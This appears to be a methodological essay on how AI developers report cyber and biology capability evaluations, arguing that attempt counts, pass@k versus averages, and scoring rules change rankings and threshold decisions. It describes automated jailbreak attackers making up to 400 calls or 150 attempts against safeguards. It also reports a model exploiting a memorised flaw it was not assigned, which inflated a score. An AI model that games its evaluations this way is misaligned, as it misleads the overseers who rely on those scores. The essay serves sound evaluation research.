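| Astra | CyScenarioBench | 10 | – | – | 59% on average, 9 solved at least once |
| Opus 5 | ExploitBench | 41 | 5 in each of two setups | 300 turns, 12 hours | 70% of milestones, pooled over three attempts |
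| Opus 5 | Firefox 147 | 50 | 5 | – | 52.4% of attempts |
| Opus 5 | OSS-Fuzz | about 830 | – | – | 4 full exploits |
| Opus 5 | ExploitGym | 869 | – | 2 or 6 hours | 22.0% |
| Opus 5 | CyScenarioBench | 9 | – | – | 33.7% on average |
| Opus 5 | The Last Ones | 1 | 10 | 100 million tokens | 8 of 10 attempts |

OpenAI states the number of attempts for two of its eight tests, and Anthropic for three of its six. Leaving this number out matters most when the result is a count of solved tasks. On Sandbox Bench, a set of security challenges modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, Astra solved 10 of 22. If OpenAI made one attempt at each challenge, Astra succeeded in 45.5% of attempts. If OpenAI made ten attempts at each and counted a challenge as solved when any attempt succeeded, the average success rate could be as low as 4.5%.

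Scoring differs too. On ExploitGym, a model has to capture a secret by running its own code on the target, and an AI judge then has to confirm that it used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that was taking the test, so each model had a different judge. ExploitBench is more lenient about which flaw a model uses. OpenAI reports that on one ExploitBench task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used another known flaw it recalled from its training. The attempt still reached full code execution.

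Neither rule quite measures how useful a model is to an attacker. An attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so ExploitGym's rule can understate that usefulness. But an old flaw that the model has memorized is useful only against software that nobody has updated, and OpenAI warns that such memorization may have inflated its ExploitBench scores.

### The same benchmark with three attempts and with five

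noze lists ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for a Claude model, which matches Anthropic's figure for Opus 5. The numbers look comparable but come from different calculations. The benchmark divides each attack into 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. OpenAI counts every milestone that a model reached in any of five attempts, and gives full credit if any attempt ran arbitrary code. Anthropic counts the milestones reached in three attempts chosen at random from five.

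Anthropic publishes enough detail to show how much pooling attempts raises a score. When Opus 5 was automatically prompted to continue if it stopped early, it reached an average of 10.14 of the 16 milestones per attempt, or 63%. Pooling three attempts raised this to 70%. Two more attempts would probably add a few more points, and the rule on full credit might add others. These extra points would hardly affect Astra's lead, but they could remove much of the 8.5-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

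The score is much lower if the attacker needs a complete exploit. Opus 5 produced one in 99 of the 410 attempts across both setups, or 24%. Since it made ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, it must have exploited at least 10 of them (24%) and could have exploited them all. Listing the number of successes for each flaw in the card would have shown the exact share.

### How four attempts change SRE-Bench

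SRE-Bench is the only cyber test in the table with scores for both one attempt and several. Astra scores 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, rises from 55.9% to 68.7%, which is still well below Astra's score with one attempt.

The three extra attempts eliminated 93% of Astra's failures but only 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If all the tasks were equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, four attempts would have raised its score to 96%. Most of its failures must therefore come from tasks on which it rarely or never succeeds. (The 262 tasks are versions of only 19 programs, so a model that can't handle one program may fail a dozen or more tasks for the same reason.)

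Comparing the models at the same number of attempts also favors the one that uses more tokens. OpenAI reports that Astra's four attempts together used about a quarter as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol's four, so one Sol attempt uses about as many tokens as four by Astra. On that basis, Sol scores 55.9% and Astra 99.2%, a gap of 43 percentage points instead of 32.

### What averages leave open

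The Firefox test shows what readers lose without results for each task. Anthropic gave models 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the browser and ran five attempts from each group. The test left out the browser's outer layer of protection. The first two columns below are Anthropic's results, and the last is calculated from them.

| Model | Full exploits in 250 attempts | Success rate | Possible range of pass@5 |
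|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% | 90% to 100% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% | 54% to 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 8.8% | 10% to 44% |

Opus 4.8's 22 successes could all come from five groups of crashes, or each could come from a different group. The difference might not matter to an attacker, because all 50 groups are in the same program and one working exploit is enough to attack it. An attacker who used Opus 4.8 and chose a group at random for each attempt would succeed 8.8% of the time, and would have a 95% chance of at least one exploit after 33 attempts. Opus 4.8's success rate is a tenth of Mythos 5's, but the two models are almost equally useful to an attacker who can make 33 attempts.

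On CyScenarioBench, the gap between two models also depends on how attempts are counted. Astra's average success rate is 59%, more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%, but Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, which is one and a half times Sol's six. Anthropic reports only averages, on nine scenarios. Opus 5's average of 33.7% means that it solved four or more of the nine at least once, and possibly all of them.

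The two companies also used different numbers of scenarios, nine for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI. If Anthropic's nine are among OpenAI's ten, leaving out the tenth could move Astra's score from 59% to anywhere between 54% and 66%. Astra would still be ahead of Mythos 5, which scored 47.0% on the nine, but by an unknown margin.

Government results have similar gaps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four percentages fit 105 attempts per model, which would be 21 tasks with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded on only three more attempts than Mythos Preview, and its pass@5 could be anywhere from 71% to 100%.

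The choice between the best attempt and the average can reverse a ranking. AISI's "Doing Life" is a simulated network with 23 steps and some basic defences. In the findings that Anthropic reproduces, Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22, further than any earlier model, while Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached step 21. But Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than either of them. The best attempt is the better guide to whether a model may soon finish the network, provided that AISI made the same number of attempts with each model, because more attempts give a model more chances at an unusually good one.

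### Attempts and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's decision about Astra depended on whether the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The most direct evidence came from tests on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the browser's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into the core of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how many times it ran these tests.

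Omitting the number of attempts matters less when the result is positive. The definition concerns what the model can do, and one success proves that it can, however many failures came before. Readers still need the number to estimate what the attack would cost someone else. Attempts are also harder than usual to count here because Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers, so what OpenAI calls one evaluation may contain dozens of partly separate attempts at the same problem.

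A negative result is much less informative when the number of attempts isn't reported. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI gives neither the number of attempts nor the budget behind these results, so although on their own they suggest that the model was below Critical, they are weak evidence against the successes in OpenAI's own tests.

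OpenAI decided that a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, was below Critical. On the version of ExploitBench with recent flaws, GPT-6 Sol's highest success rate was 5.5%, compared with 31.5% for Astra. If each flaw were equally hard for GPT-6 Sol, it would need seven attempts to exceed Astra's single-attempt rate. More attempts wouldn't help at all if it always succeeded on a few flaws and never on the rest. The published average fits both possibilities, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by retrying.

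This calculation wouldn't overturn the decision. OpenAI based it on all the evidence, including tests on which GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Matching Astra on one benchmark also wouldn't make a model Critical. But the calculation makes the sixfold gap in success rates weaker evidence than it looks. The gap itself is also uncertain, because noze lists 39.0% for Astra on the same test. Different amounts of reasoning or a repeated run might explain the difference.

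The cost of a success appears only as a ratio. Irregular estimated that, at equal token prices, a success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol. That ratio alone isn't enough to calculate how many attempts an attacker's budget would pay for.

### Majority votes and human baselines in biology

OpenAI's four tests for its High level of biological risk consist of questions, mostly about why laboratory work has failed. OpenAI compares the scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance. The table lists the measures OpenAI states for GPT-6 Sol. Cons@32 is the score from a majority vote over 32 answers.

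| Test | Measure | Threshold | GPT-6 Sol | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology | pass@1 | 31% | 50.6% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | pass@1 | 54% | 44.4% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | cons@32 | 80% | 79.2% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | pass@1 | 36.4% | 45.3% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Pass@1 is sensible where the threshold comes from individual experts, because a model with ten chances at each question would have an unfair advantage over a scientist who answered once. The threshold for the tacit knowledge test is instead based on the experts' most common answer, so a majority vote by the model is a fair match.

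GPT-6 Sol's 79.2% on that test is equivalent to 47.5 of the 60 questions, and the threshold is 48. With only 60 questions, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the score doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-6 Sol as High didn't depend on this score.

Refusals had a larger effect. Astra scores 63.3% on the tacit knowledge test if refusals count as failures and 90.0% if they count as successes, and the threshold lies between the two. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. That figure can't establish that the model has the capability, because a model that refused nine times in ten would get a high score whatever its ability.

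Anthropic's thresholds for biology are more explicit about repeated attempts. In a test developed with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, models analyze measurements of RNA sequences and design new sequences. Anthropic ran each model eight times, with two hours of tool use and a million tokens per attempt, and compared the model's average score with the scores of 57 human participants. The first of two benchmarks is an average above the participants' 75th percentile, which Opus 5 exceeded. The second is an average above the best participant's score.

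One of Opus 5's eight attempts beat the best participant on a measure of how well it predicted the properties of the top sequences. Anthropic doesn't apply its benchmarks to that measure. If it had, and had counted the best attempt instead of the average, Opus 5 would have passed the second benchmark. Using the average is reasonable for comparing a model with people who each tried once. The best of eight is closer to what a well-equipped group could get, since the group could test all eight sets of designs in a laboratory and keep the one that worked.

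Anthropic also ran a version that gave each model the reports and scores from eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Each model then had 24 hours and two million tokens to improve on them, so this version measures learning from earlier attempts. In this version, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on most measures, although it had matched or beaten Mythos 5 in several comparisons without the reports.

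Evaluators can also give a model more chances at a high score without making more attempts at a task. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 5 from different stages of training and reported the highest score on each biology test. On one long virology task, that score was 0.802, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Taking the maximum of several noisy scores raises the result, which could easily account for the 0.002 difference. Erring toward a higher score is cautious in a safety test, and Anthropic already treated the model as able to help with known weapons.

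### Two failures as evidence against a threshold

The number of attempts mattered more in Anthropic's decision about new kinds of biological weapons. Opus 5 roughly matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less capable overall and didn't cross the threshold, citing additional evidence about how the models handle open-ended work.

Its detailed example is a harmless project that gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a close relative of that target. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. Opus 5 had two runs, with different settings and an early version of the model. One produced 17 unranked designs after giving up part of the goal, and the other produced nothing.

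If both models were equally likely to finish, and one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that the successful run was Mythos 5's. Opus 5's two failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't repeated the experiment at scale. The transcripts are better evidence than the counts, because they show Opus 5 spending hours checking its own methods, and Anthropic saw the same habit in other work. But Opus 5 could still succeed on some attempts even if this habit ruins others, and someone with $100,000 could run the project ten times.

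### More retries in safeguard tests

Developers already assume a persistent attacker when they test safeguards. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker tries to get harmful help over several turns and adjusts to the model's answers. OpenAI plots the result against the number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them, so the curve shows pass^k for the defender.

Anthropic gives its automated attacker up to 400 calls to the model per task and lets it return to an earlier point in the conversation. An outside company, Gray Swan, made 150 attempts per task. But for cyber capability tests, the largest number of attempts per task stated in either card's text is ten. A criminal who would try 150 times to get past a safeguard would presumably also run an attack more than five times if the first five failed.

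Cost explains part of the difference, since a conversation is much cheaper to run than an attempt at "The Last Ones". But this reason doesn't apply to every capability test, because many of the tasks in these cards are much shorter than a whole network attack. A curve like OpenAI's for safeguards would be just as informative for capabilities.

### What evaluators could publish

The number of attempts and successes for every task would be the most useful addition and the easiest to make. For the Firefox test, this would be 50 numbers between 0 and 5 for each model. Readers could then use the estimators described earlier to calculate pass@1, pass@5, pass^5 and every value in between. Developers who worry that the results would point attackers to vulnerable products could leave the tasks unnamed, as OpenAI already does with the software that Astra broke into.

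Evaluators also need to state the limit on each attempt in units that others can use. On ExploitGym, OpenAI limited tokens but not time, while Anthropic limited time to two or six hours. Readers can't convert one limit into the other without knowing the model's speed. OpenAI also plots success against output tokens, which lets readers see the result for smaller budgets. Irregular asks evaluators to report what they spent before giving up, which would give readers similar information about tasks without any successes.

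A third proposal is to choose k before the test, because an evaluator who sees the results first can pick the value that supports a preferred conclusion, even unintentionally. With p at 5%, a developer who wants to report less than 50% can choose k = 12, and a critic who wants more than 75% can choose k = 30. Publishing the whole curve partly solves this problem, because readers are then less influenced by any single value of k.

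Some evaluators may prefer to add attempts until the score levels off. Levelling off is a useful sign that they have enough attempts for small k, but it can't prove that a patient attacker would gain nothing from more attempts. A curve that looks flat over ten attempts may still rise over a thousand if the remaining tasks are very hard but not impossible.

The main objection to larger values of k is that they can make any model look dangerous. OpenAI's tacit knowledge test has four possible answers per question and a threshold of 80%. Random guessing scores 25% with one attempt and 82% with pass@6, so it would cross the threshold with no knowledge of biology. A majority vote doesn't have this problem, because extra random guesses don't make the correct answer more likely to win.

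The objection holds for tests like this one, where an attacker cannot tell which of the six guesses is correct. It is weaker for tasks where success is obvious. If a model breaks into a copy of a system once in a hundred attempts, the attacker has a working attack. More attempts also do not bring every model to a high score. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 13 points on SRE-Bench from three more attempts.

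A better way to limit k is to derive it from the resources of a specified attacker. Wei and colleagues start from a fixed amount of computing and ask what an attacker could achieve with it. They relate this to SB-1047, a vetoed California bill that would have applied the same rules to a model and to modified versions of it made with less than a set amount of computing. An evaluator could set a sum of money instead. If each attempt costs $10, an attacker with $1,000 has k = 100, as long as they can recognise a success and the target allows that many retries.

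Measuring pass@100 directly takes at least 100 attempts per task. At $10 an attempt, testing one model on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost $71,000. A large developer can afford this for a major release. An institute with less money could use the forecasting method described earlier and label the result as a forecast.

A developer that decides which attacker to assume could still pick a conveniently weak one. If it assumes three attempts and no practice, it will conclude that most models are safe. If the report gives the number of successes for each task, a critic who expects a richer or more patient attacker can recalculate the score for any k up to the number of attempts the developer made.
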